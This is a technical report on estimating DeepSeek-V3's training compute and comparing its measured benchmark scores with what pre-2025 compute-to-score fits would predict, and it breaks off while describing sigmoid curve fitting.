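# What Pre-2025 Scaling Fits Would Have Predicted for DeepSeek-V3's Benchmark Scores

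## What is being predicted, and from what?

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it on 26 December 2024 and published its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone with enough hardware can run and test it. In the accompanying technical report, DeepSeek (2024) claimed performance comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the leading closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

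DeepSeek-V3 took surprisingly little computing to train. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on Nvidia's H800, which The Decoder describes as a downgraded chip that the company used because US export restrictions limited its access to better ones. DeepSeek-V3 outscored Llama 3.1 405B, the best earlier model with public weights, which took Meta 30.8 million GPU-hours, according to *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter from the weeks after the release. DeepSeek put the cost of its run at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, and stated that this leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Interconnects guessed that the trial runs for the main training stage took another two to four times the reported amount of computing. The $5.576 million therefore covers one successful run,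 and a fair comparison is with single runs of other models.

DeepSeek-V3 is now a historical case. DeepSeek has released successors, including an updated V3 in March 2025. The original ranked 5th of 87 tracked models at its release and 154th of 240 in an undated copy of *DeepSeek-V3*, a page from Epoch AI, a research institute that follows AI progress.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 to 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, roughly a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B took. Earlier models give some idea of the test scores a model usually gets with this much computing. What scores would a fit to those models have predicted for DeepSeek-V3, and how far off would that prediction have been?

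Predicting benchmark scores from compute is useful because outsiders cannot test every model. When a developer keeps a system in-house, its declared compute is one of the few facts others can use to guess its abilities. For similar reasons, some laws impose duties once a model's compute passes a threshold. A high score can also make people suspect that the declared compute is too low. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, mention that some observers doubted DeepSeek's training figures. DeepSeek-V3 is a good case for checking both inferences because the company itemized the compute and anyone can measure the scores.

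### Training compute, and what it pays for

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the hardware performs to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. For language models there is a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers in a model. Developers split the training text into tokens, which are words and word fragments. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's public table of compute and benchmark scores.

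GPU-hours give a second estimate of training compute when multiplied by the chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed the run used. The two estimates seldom agree exactly. For Llama 3 70B, Epoch AI got 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP from the formula and 9.8 × 10^24 from GPU-hours, and settled on a value in between. The uncertainty is greater for closed models. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% range from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. Training compute figures that are treated as known are often uncertain by a factor of two or more.

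Nearly all of this compute goes into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. In post-training, the developer turns it into a chat model by training it further on example answers and rewarding it for good ones. DeepSeek-V3 was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million GPU-hours, less than 0.2%.

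That small remainder can affect the score considerably. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with post-trained models of the same pre-training compute on six benchmarks. The base models came close to the best post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, but fell far short on hard mathematics problems and on following instructions. So a comparison of a base model with a chat model can show a gap that is not caused by a difference in training compute.

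### Dense models and mixture-of-experts models

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. The "parameters" in the formula above can then mean only one thing.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Much of it consists of parallel sub-networks called experts. For each token, a small routing component scores the experts and sends the token to only a few of them. The model has 671 billion total parameters but uses only 37 billion, its active parameters, on any one token. This design lets developers build models that store more without a matching increase in the work per token. Sanderson and colleagues point out that it saves only arithmetic, since the hardware must still hold all the experts in memory and move data between them.

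A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model's training compute scales with its active parameters, and Epoch AI calculates it that way. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, so using the total in the formula would overstate its training compute by a factor of 18.

### From loss to scores

The phrase "scaling law" originally referred to loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen, so lower is better, and it falls smoothly as compute grows. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) gives the usual form:

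loss = (c / c₀)^(−γ)

Here c is the training compute, and c₀ and γ are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. If γ were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the loss by about 11%. The law is a straight line when loss and compute are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, and its score is at least one step further from compute than loss is. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, describes this as a major difficulty in forecasting, because existing scaling laws typically predict loss rather than benchmark performance. It adds that these laws can be noisy because they are based on small training runs. Meta's researchers first used compute to predict how much probability the model would give to the correct answers, then converted that probability into accuracy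 with an S-shaped curve. Other researchers fit benchmark accuracy directly to training compute, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues do in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025).

The S-shape arises because scores are bounded. Every test has a maximum score, and a test with four options per question also has a floor, since guessing earns 25%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that scores generally follow a roughly S-shaped path as compute grows, staying flat while the test is too hard, rising steeply in the middle, and flattening again near the top. The same tenfold increase in compute can therefore add almost nothing to the score on one test and many points on another.

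Factors other than pre-training compute also affect benchmark scores. Some models in Epoch AI's table score worse than random guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, because they don't follow the required answer format. A developer can also tune a model toward a particular test. Zhang and colleagues cite a small Llama derivative, whose name begins with "Benchmaxx", that scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark. The next-best model built on the same base, with identical pre-training compute, scored 36%. They did not try to establish the cause of the gap.

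A company that forecasts its own next model can hold the data and training method fairly constant, but an outsider has to work with finished models from many developers. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, note that model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into performance. A curve fitted to all of them therefore averages over many training methods, and individual models will lie far from it.

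### An invented example

A compute-to-benchmark fit is a curve fitted to the scores of many models that gives an expected score for any amount of training compute. In a made-up example, the scores of thirty older models lie around a straight line that passes through 40% at 10^24 FLOP and rises 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. A new model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 50%.

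The fit predicts 40%. The residual is the measured score minus the predicted one, here +10 percentage points.

Whether 10 points is a lot depends on how widely the older models' scores scatter around the line. If their residuals have a standard deviation of about 6 points, the 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain a single new model's score 95 times in 100, runs from roughly 28% to 52%, which includes the new model's score. This interval is wider than the band of uncertainty around the line because individual models would differ from the average even if we knew it exactly. Some of the scatter is due to chance. On a 198-question test, the score of a model that would get half of all such questions right has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

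The compute-equivalent residual puts the miss in units of compute. It is the factor by which compute would have to rise before the fit predicted the measured score. The line reaches 50% at 10^25 FLOP, so the factor is 10. For a straight line in general,

compute-equivalent residual = 10^(residual ÷ points gained per tenfold compute)

The model in this example is within the ordinary scatter, even though it scores as well as a model with ten times the compute. The factor also depends heavily on the slope. If the line had gained 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same 10-point residual would have given a factor of about 3.

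Now suppose someone counts the new model's compute differently and gets 10^25 FLOP. The prediction becomes 50% and the residual becomes zero, even though the model and its score haven't changed.

Sanderson and colleagues use a related measure, the compute-equivalent gain, which they take from earlier work by Davidson and colleagues. It is the compute of a baseline model divided by that of a more efficient model with equal performance. Using GPU-hours, they get about 11 for DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.1 405B, but warn that the two runs used different chips and differed in other ways. Because the baseline is a single model, the factor of 11 overstates DeepSeek-V3's efficiency gain if Llama 3.1 405B scored poorly for its compute, and checking this requires a fit to many models.

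### Rules for a fair test

The test is retrospective: everyone who runs it already knows how DeepSeek-V3 scored. Four rules keep that knowledge out of the prediction.

The fit may include only models released before 26 December 2024. Later models benefited from later methods, possibly including DeepSeek's own published ones, and would pull the curve toward the result being predicted. Researchers call this backtesting. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a version that fits lower-compute models and predicts the one with the most compute. This worked on the benchmark in question as long as the compute of the fitted models came within about a factor of 100 of that of the predicted model. DeepSeek-V3's compute, by contrast, lies well inside the range of the older models when active parameters are counted, so the fit has to extrapolate in time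 rather than in compute. The compute needed for a given score falls over the years as methods improve, a trend known as algorithmic progress, so a fit that ignores dates will tend to underpredict a new model's scores.

All the scores, including DeepSeek-V3's, should come from the same questions, instructions and marking. Epoch AI gave essentially the same instructions to every model in its GPQA Diamond table, but DeepSeek-V3 is not in that table, so its score has to come from elsewhere. That score should also reflect ability rather than memorized test questions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found similar GPQA results on paraphrased questions and on a small unpublished set (*DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, 2025), which offers some reassurance about memorization.

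An analyst must also count compute the same way for DeepSeek-V3 and every older MoE model in the fit, using either active or total parameters throughout. Otherwise, the residual will partly reflect the difference in counting methods.

The last rule is that the choice of curve shape should rest only on the older models or on work published before DeepSeek-V3's release. A straight line, an S-curve and a flexible spline can all fit the same older models and still predict different scores, so someone who has seen the actual scores can pick the shape that makes the error look small or large. S-curves qualify because Ruan and colleagues had proposed them by May 2024. A prediction made under this rule is still weaker than a forecast written down in advance, so it helps to report what the rejected shapes would have predicted.

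### What researchers have already published

Nobody appears to have published the whole exercise, though several papers come close. This is based on only three searches of a preprint archive and one of the open web, which could have missed a study.

The closest existing analysis is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which fits MMLU-Pro scores to compute for 809 models, adjusting for release period and developer. Its data run to March 2025 and include DeepSeek-V3, so the model's own score influenced the fitted curve. The paper puts DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP. This matches the standard formula applied to all 671 billion parameters, which suggests that the estimate uses total rather than active parameters.

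Zhang and colleagues come closer to the rules. They fitted models from one period, tested the fit on the next, and stayed within the range of compute that both periods covered. But they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models at a given compute exceed, whereas calculating a residual requires the expected score. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) compares its prediction of about 2.5 million GPU-hours for training DeepSeek-V3 with the reported 2.8 million, but its formulas don't directly concern performance.

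An answer therefore has to combine published fits with a new calculation from Epoch AI's table, which lists both a compute estimate and a score for older models.

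## How much compute did DeepSeek-V3 use?

DeepSeek published the model's size, the amount of training text and the GPU-hours, which are enough to work out the total training compute. The standard formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A per-token FLOP count published by DeepSeek's engineers gives 3.7 × 10^24, which is higher because it includes some operations that the formula omits. The GPU-hours give an upper limit, because each chip can perform only a fixed maximum number of operations per second.

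### From parameters and tokens

The 6 in the formula is the number of operations per parameter per training token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. Training then runs a backward pass, which goes through the model's layers in reverse. For each parameter, it calculates how the error depends on the parameter, which shows how to adjust it to reduce the error, and how the error depends on the incoming number, which is needed to continue the calculation in the preceding layer. Each of these calculations takes another multiplication and addition, so the backward pass takes four operations and the total is six.

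With DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI did the same calculation in an analysis of R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, and rounded the result to 3 × 10^24.

Anyone can check the figure of 37 billion active parameters, because DeepSeek published the model's configuration file. From the dimensions in that file, Epoch AI calculated that the routed experts contain 653 billion parameters. Each token uses 8 of the 256 routed experts in a layer, or one in 32, so it uses about 20 billion of those parameters. It also uses nearly all of the remaining 18 billion, for a total of about 38 billion, which is close to DeepSeek's figure. The token count is harder to verify, because the amount of training text can't be determined from the weights.

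### The cost of attention

Attention is the step in which a language model relates each token to the earlier tokens in the text. The formula includes the compute for attention's parameters but not for the comparisons between tokens, which use no parameters and take more compute as the text gets longer.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts the full training compute at about 250 billion operations per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens. The formula gives 6 × 37 billion = 222 billion. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, the higher figure comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 13% more than the formula's total.

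Attention adds much less to the total for Llama 3.1 405B. Zhao and colleagues list 2,448 billion operations per token, less than 1% more than the formula's 2,430 billion. Attention is a larger share of DeepSeek-V3's compute partly because its experts reduce the rest of the computation so much. Llama 3.1 405B used 11.5 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 by the formula and 10.3 times as much with attention included, so the ratio changes little.

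The per-token operation counts may be off by around 10%. The same list has 394 billion operations per token for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. The formula gives 432 billion, and attention should make the true count even higher.

The total also depends on whether it includes comparisons between tokens that efficient software skips. A model that predicts the next token can use only earlier tokens, so about half of the possible comparisons are useless. Zhao and colleagues report that their chips each ran at 385 trillion operations per second without the useless half and 432 trillion with it. Including that half would raise the total to about 4.1 × 10^24 operations.

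### What the chips could have done

The hardware calculation starts from time instead of text:

training compute = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the fraction of the chip's peak speed that the run achieved. The peak depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Most developers had trained large models with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. These are less precise, but Nvidia's chips of this generation process them twice as fast. The choice of precision doesn't change the operation count or the formula for it.

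Zhao and colleagues equate their 385 trillion operations per second with 38.94% of the H800's 16-bit peak, which implies a peak of 989 trillion. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the same value. Doubling it for 8-bit arithmetic gives about 1,980 trillion. With 2.788 million GPU-hours at 100% utilization, the ceilings are:

- 16-bit arithmetic: 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP
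- 8-bit arithmetic: 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP

If the reported hours are right, the run cannot have exceeded the 8-bit ceiling, whatever the model's size or the amount of text. (Putting all 671 billion parameters into the formula gives 6.0 × 10^25, three times that ceiling.)

Nvidia sold the H800 as an SXM module and as a slower PCIe card, so some published calculations use a lower 8-bit peak. Epoch AI assumed PCIe cards with a peak of about 1,500 trillion operations per second, which would lower the 8-bit ceiling to 1.5 × 10^25. The Next Platform presumed SXM modules in *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*, and Zhao and colleagues describe their own chips as SXM, which is evidence for the higher peak.

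Utilization percentages are directly comparable only if they use the same peak speed. The formula's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP corresponds to 33% utilization against the 16-bit peak, or 17% against the 8-bit peak. Epoch AI got 23% because it divided by the 8-bit peak of the PCIe card. DeepSeek's engineers got 39% because they divided by the 16-bit peak, included attention, and measured the speed of pre-training alone.

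All of these values are plausible for a mixture-of-experts model. For pre-training on H800s, Denain and Wu assume that utilization usually falls between 15% and 35%, below their default for other chips, because the H800 moves data more slowly than the otherwise similar H100. Moving data takes especially long when the experts are spread over many GPUs. Epoch AI estimated that just sending each token's data to its experts during the forward pass could have taken 11 of the run's roughly 55 days if all of it had gone over the slower network between machines. DeepSeek avoided much of this delay by keeping traffic on faster links and computing while data was in transit. GPUs still sat idle for 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second training step while they waited for one another, according to step timings from Zhao and colleagues.

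The 39% utilization figure is not independent evidence for 3.7 × 10^24 operations. Engineers calculate utilization from the operations per token and the tokens processed per second, so working backward from it only recovers the operations per token they started with. Throughput is a better check. Zhao and colleagues report that 2,048 GPUs processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, which is close to the 2.66 million DeepSeek reported for pre-training. All of these figures come from DeepSeek, however.

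The rest of the 2.788 million GPU-hours went mostly to context extension, a 119,000-hour stage that trained the model to handle longer texts. Applying the 39% to all the hours gives 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP for the whole run.

### Why outside estimates differ

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* has one of the lowest estimates, 2.9 × 10^24. It counts a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation, which halves the total. It also assumes that most of the training used sequences of 32,000 tokens, eight times as long as in DeepSeek's per-token calculation. This greatly overstates the compute used for attention, but it raises the total by only about 60%, which is not enough to offset the halving. Redoing the calculation with 4,096-token sequences and two operations per multiply-add gives about 3.7 × 10^24, the same as the total from DeepSeek's per-token figure.

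A higher estimate comes from a thread on the forum LessWrong that Artemium started when DeepSeek announced the model. It is the product of 2.8 million GPU-hours, an 8-bit peak of 1,400 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilization of 40%, which comes to 5.6 × 10^24 operations, rounded in the thread to 6 × 10^24. DeepSeek's engineers later published a utilization of 39%, but as a share of the 16-bit peak. As a share of the 8-bit peak, it was only about half that, which accounts for most of the gap between this estimate and the others.

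Converting these disagreements into benchmark points shows how much they matter. A straight line fitted to the pre-2025 models in Epoch AI's table rises by about 11 points on GPQA Diamond for every tenfold increase in compute. This slope is our own calculation, not a published result. To get the difference between the scores predicted from two compute estimates, we multiply 11 by the base-10 logarithm of their ratio.

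| Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Change in predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* | 2.9 × 10^24 | −0.6 points |
| Standard formula, active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 | baseline |
| Per-token cost from Zhao and colleagues | 3.7 × 10^24 | +0.6 points |
| All GPU-hours at 39% of the 16-bit peak | 3.9 × 10^24 | +0.8 points |
| LessWrong thread | 5.6 × 10^24 | +2.6 points |
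| Ceiling, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^24 | +5.3 points |
| Ceiling, 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^25 | +8.6 points |

The estimates that use DeepSeek's technical details correctly run from 3.3 to 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and choosing among them changes the predicted score by less than one point. Including the LessWrong figure widens the range of predictions to about three points, which is less than the 3.5-point standard error of a single score near 50% on a 198-question test. Even if the curve were steeper, at 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, going from 3.3 to 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP would add only 1.4 points.

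The best figure for the prediction is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, because many of the compute figures for older models come from the same formula. The formula leaves out attention in both cases, so this is not the most complete count.

### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek also used a good deal of compute to prepare for the final run. Zhao and colleagues describe testing each new technique on small models, then doing limited tuning at large scale, before combining everything in a single full run. To check that 8-bit training did not harm accuracy, for example, the engineers trained versions of DeepSeek-V2, the previous model, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters.

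DeepSeek has not published a total for its experiments and failed runs. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs made up 9.6% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share were in that range, its total spending on research compute would have been four to ten times the cost of its final runs. The multiple in FLOP would probably be smaller, since experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a tuned final run.

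A comparison of single training runs should leave out the compute used for experiments, because counting it for DeepSeek-V3 but not for the other models would make DeepSeek-V3 look less efficient than it was.

The compute used for a teacher model, one whose outputs another model learns from, is harder to leave out because the teacher's training can directly improve the new model's answers. DeepSeek's technical report describes transferring reasoning skills from an R1-series model to V3 during post-training. V3's total does not include the compute used for that teacher.

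Epoch AI's estimate for R1-Zero, an early member of the series, gives a rough idea of the amount. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the V3 base model by rewarding good answers to problems. The estimate assumes 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions, 64 attempts per question and 4,000 tokens per attempt, or about 2.1 trillion tokens in all. It uses eight operations per active parameter per token instead of six, because attention takes more compute on long answers, and the total is 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The number of questions per step is a guess based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and halving it would halve the total. R1-Zero may also not be the model used to teach V3. Still, adding the full amount would raise V3's compute by 19% and its predicted score by only 0.8 points.

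Generating the teacher's example answers takes far less compute than training the teacher, because it needs no backward pass. Epoch AI estimated that the last set of examples used to train R1 contained about 6.4 billion tokens. Generating that many tokens with a model that has 37 billion active parameters takes roughly 10^21 FLOP, or 0.03% of V3's training compute. If DeepSeek had kept only one draft in a hundred, generation would have added just 3% to V3's training compute.

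Synthetic text for pre-training could take more compute, depending on how much there was and which model generated it. Generating a trillion tokens with a dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter of V3's total, not counting the compute used to train the dense model.

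## What did DeepSeek-V3 score?

DeepSeek reported that DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.1% on GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI measured 57%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis got 56%, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek's latest open source language model competes with GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI's figure is the best to compare with a prediction, because Epoch AI also tested the older models in the fit. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, Epoch AI measured 65%.

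### Which version counts

The relevant scores are from the December 2024 release, because DeepSeek's declared compute covers only the training that produced it. The March 2025 update is a different model with nearly the same name, and it scores higher on some tests. The Decoder gives the update 55% on Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing in several programming languages, while Epoch AI lists 48% for the December release.

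People can easily test the wrong version because the API name "deepseek-chat" points to whichever model DeepSeek is serving at the time. Epoch AI's table of older models lists that name for both DeepSeek-V2 and its successor, V2.5. Epoch AI distinguishes the two V3 releases, with a separate entry for *DeepSeek-V3 (Mar 2025)*.

### The base model

DeepSeek tested the base model on several dozen benchmarks. These six are the most useful for comparison with older models:

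| Benchmark | What it tests | Examples in the prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects | 5 | 87.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question | 5 | 64.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning tasks that earlier language models did badly on | 3 | 87.5% |
| GSM8K | School-level arithmetic word problems | 8 | 89.3% |
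| MATH | Competition mathematics | 4 | 61.6% |
| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions | 0 | 65.2% |

Testers usually put a few solved examples before the question so that a base model will naturally continue with an answer. For MMLU and MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek calculated the probability the model assigned to each option and counted the most probable one as the model's answer. On the other four tests, the model had to write its answer.

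DeepSeek ran the base versions of Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V2 through the same internal software. It says V2's scores differ slightly from those it published earlier because the software had changed. Base-model scores from different developers' papers are therefore not strictly comparable, even when the benchmark and the number of examples match.

### The chat model

DeepSeek's results for the chat model include the harder tests:

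| Benchmark | What it tests | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | As above | 88.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | As above | 75.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions with four options | 59.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 problems from the MATH dataset | 90.2% |
| AIME 2024 | A US mathematics exam for strong high-school students | 39.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | Recent programming-contest problems | 40.5% with written reasoning, 37.6% without |
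| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in published software | 42.0% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 24.9% |

Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that experts with PhDs score 65%, while skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access. DeepSeek-V3 scored close to the experts, and frontier models now score above 90%.

The chat model beats the base model by 11.5 points on MMLU-Pro but by only 1.4 on MMLU. Post-training may not explain all of the MMLU-Pro gap, because the testing method also differed. The chat model could write up to 8,192 tokens per answer, while the base model could not work through a question before answering.

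V3's results are also uneven across subjects. It beat GPT-4o by about 16 points on MATH-500 but trailed it by 13 on SimpleQA. DeepSeek attributes the weak SimpleQA result to devoting more of the training text to Chinese knowledge, and V3 did lead on a Chinese version of the test. The size of the residual will therefore depend on the benchmark.

### Independent measurements

| Benchmark (chat model) | DeepSeek | Artificial Analysis | Epoch AI |
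|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.5% | 87% | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 56% | 57% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 85% | – |
| MATH Level 5 | – | – | 65% |

DeepSeek's own score for DeepSeek-V3 is the highest on every benchmark that has more than one reported score. It is higher by 1.5 points on MMLU, two to three on GPQA Diamond and five on MATH-500.

A gap of this size on GPQA Diamond is common. Epoch AI compared its results with the developers' claims for eight models, not including V3. The claims were 0.7 points higher on average, and the largest difference in either direction was 2.8 points. Epoch AI found none of the differences statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence that the scores agree than it seems, because the error margin includes chance variation in which questions are on the test, and both sides used the same questions.

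Some gaps are larger. Anthropic claimed 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in test settings, though it could not identify which ones because developers often don't report their prompt and temperature.

Some apparent disagreements come from different tests with similar names. Epoch AI gives V3 16% on "Mock AIME", while DeepSeek reports 39.2% on AIME 2024, but Mock AIME is a practice exam with different questions. HumanEval scores also vary. The base model's 65.2% is for Python, the chat model's 82.6% in DeepSeek's report covers eight programming languages, and Artificial Analysis published 92%.

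### Why the same model gets different scores

Differences in prompts are one reason reported scores differ. In its newsletter, Epoch AI compared how four public testing libraries run GPQA Diamond and found that each used different wording or system messages. The libraries' default temperatures, which control how randomly a model chooses each token, ranged from 0 (always choosing the most probable token) to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the model's average score varied from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with a single setup varied about as much.

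Prompt wording probably explains little of the difference for V3. DeepSeek took its GPQA prompt from simple-evals, one of those four libraries, and the prompt in Epoch AI's older table is almost identical. Neither prompt includes solved examples. The sampling did differ. DeepSeek averaged over several temperatures, while Epoch AI currently uses the default temperature of each model's API.

Answer extraction can matter more, since Epoch AI gives no credit for a right answer in the wrong format. Mathematics graders must also decide whether two expressions are equal, and Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* page describes three ways to do this. Simple text matching treats 5/2 and 2.5 as different answers, algebra software recognizes them as equal, and a second language model can judge less regular cases. Epoch AI uses the language model for its published charts. Different marking rules could explain why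 the gap between DeepSeek's and Artificial Analysis's scores is wider on MATH-500 than on the multiple-choice tests, but neither has published enough detail to confirm this.

Scores for open-weight models have a further source of error, because many companies host the models and some do it badly. Epoch AI ran several open models through different hosts and found empty replies, answers cut off early and requests that timed out. If a request still failed after three retries, Epoch counted it as a wrong answer. Most such faults can only lower a score, so a developer that tests its model on its own machines has an advantage even if it does nothing improper.

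Scores on SWE-bench Verified depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. In Epoch AI's review, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points. DeepSeek tested V3 with the Agentless scaffold, so the 42% score measures the model and scaffold together and is a poor basis for a residual.

### How precise is 57%?

For a single run through a test, the standard error is:

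standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. With p = 0.57 and n = 198, the standard error is 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. Each question is worth about half a percentage point, so DeepSeek's 59.1% and Artificial Analysis's 56% differ by about six questions.

This error has two parts. A different set of 198 questions might have been easier or harder for the model, and the model might answer the same question differently the next time. Repeating the test reduces only the second part. Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond 16 times for most models, which reduces it to at most 3.5 ÷ √16 = 0.9 points. The first part remains, and Epoch AI's standard errors for the eight models in its comparison with developers' claims were between 2.0 and 3.2 points. A standard error of 3 points for V3 would give a 95% interval from about 51% to 63%.

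That interval is too wide for judging whether the three measurements of V3 agree. All three used the same questions, so their scores can differ only because the model's answers vary between runs or because the test settings differ. Adding the interval to the uncertainty of the fit would also be wrong, because the older models' scores contain the same kind of error and their scatter around the curve already reflects it.

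Longer tests give more precise scores. MATH Level 5 has 1,324 questions, and the same formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points at a score of 65%. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the standard error for one run is 8.9 points at a score of 39%. DeepSeek averaged 16 runs, but 30 questions are still too few to detect a small residual.

### Do Epoch AI's newer scores match its older table?

Epoch AI probably tested V3 with a newer system than the one it used for its table of older models. In February 2025, it announced in *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* that it had completely overhauled how it runs benchmarks. A change in the system could raise or lower V3's score relative to the older models' scores.

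Models that Epoch AI has tested both ways show how large the effect might be. By our own comparison of its published figures, four models have a GPQA Diamond score in the older table and another in later material:

| Model | Older table | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 58% | 55% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 49% | 51% |
| Yi-34B | 16% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 14% | 13% |

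The changes are small and go in both directions, so they don't justify adjusting V3's 57%. That score could still be off by up to about three points.

On MATH Level 5, we have scores under both systems for only one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 53% in Epoch AI's older table and 57% on its current page. If the new system raised V3's score by the same amount, V3 would have scored about 61% under the old one. One model is too few to justify a correction, but a small positive residual on this test could come from the change of system.

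Using DeepSeek's 59.1% instead would not avoid the problem. DeepSeek's scores for Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o are within a point of those in Epoch AI's older table, but its 65.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is seven points higher.

### The scores to use

| Comparison | Score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, with Epoch AI's older models | 57% | 56–59% |
| MATH Level 5, with Epoch AI's older models | 65% | 61–65% |
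| MATH-500, with other chat models | 85% or 90.2%, matching the source of the other scores | 85–90% |
| MMLU, with other chat models | 88.5% | 87–88.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, with other chat models | 75.9% | DeepSeek's figure only |
| Any test of base models | The base-model table above | DeepSeek's figures only |

The ranges cover differences between testers and testing systems, but not chance variation from which questions are on the test. Our fit has a slope of 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, so using a GPQA Diamond score of 59.1% instead of 56% would multiply the compute-equivalent residual by about 1.9. The choice of tester therefore matters more than the choice among the careful compute estimates, which changed the prediction by less than a point.

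## How is a benchmark score predicted from compute?

Researchers predict benchmark scores from compute in four main ways. They fit one curve to finished models from many developers, extrapolate from a developer's own small training runs, estimate how efficiently each model family turns compute into ability, or estimate the score that only the best models reach with a given amount of compute. Outsiders can apply only the first and last methods to DeepSeek-V3, because the other two require information about its training recipe that they don't have. The single curve predicts a typical model's score, and the estimate for the best models gives a rough upper limit.

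### One curve for many developers' models

The simplest method is regression. An analyst chooses a type of curve and adjusts its constants until the squared distances between the curve and the models' scores add up to as little as possible. For a straight line, the formula is:

expected score = a + b × log₁₀(training compute)

The constant b is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute. A straight line has no floor or ceiling, so it eventually predicts scores below random guessing and above 100%. An S-curve, or sigmoid, avoids this:

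expected score = floor + (ceiling − floor) ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀(training compute)))

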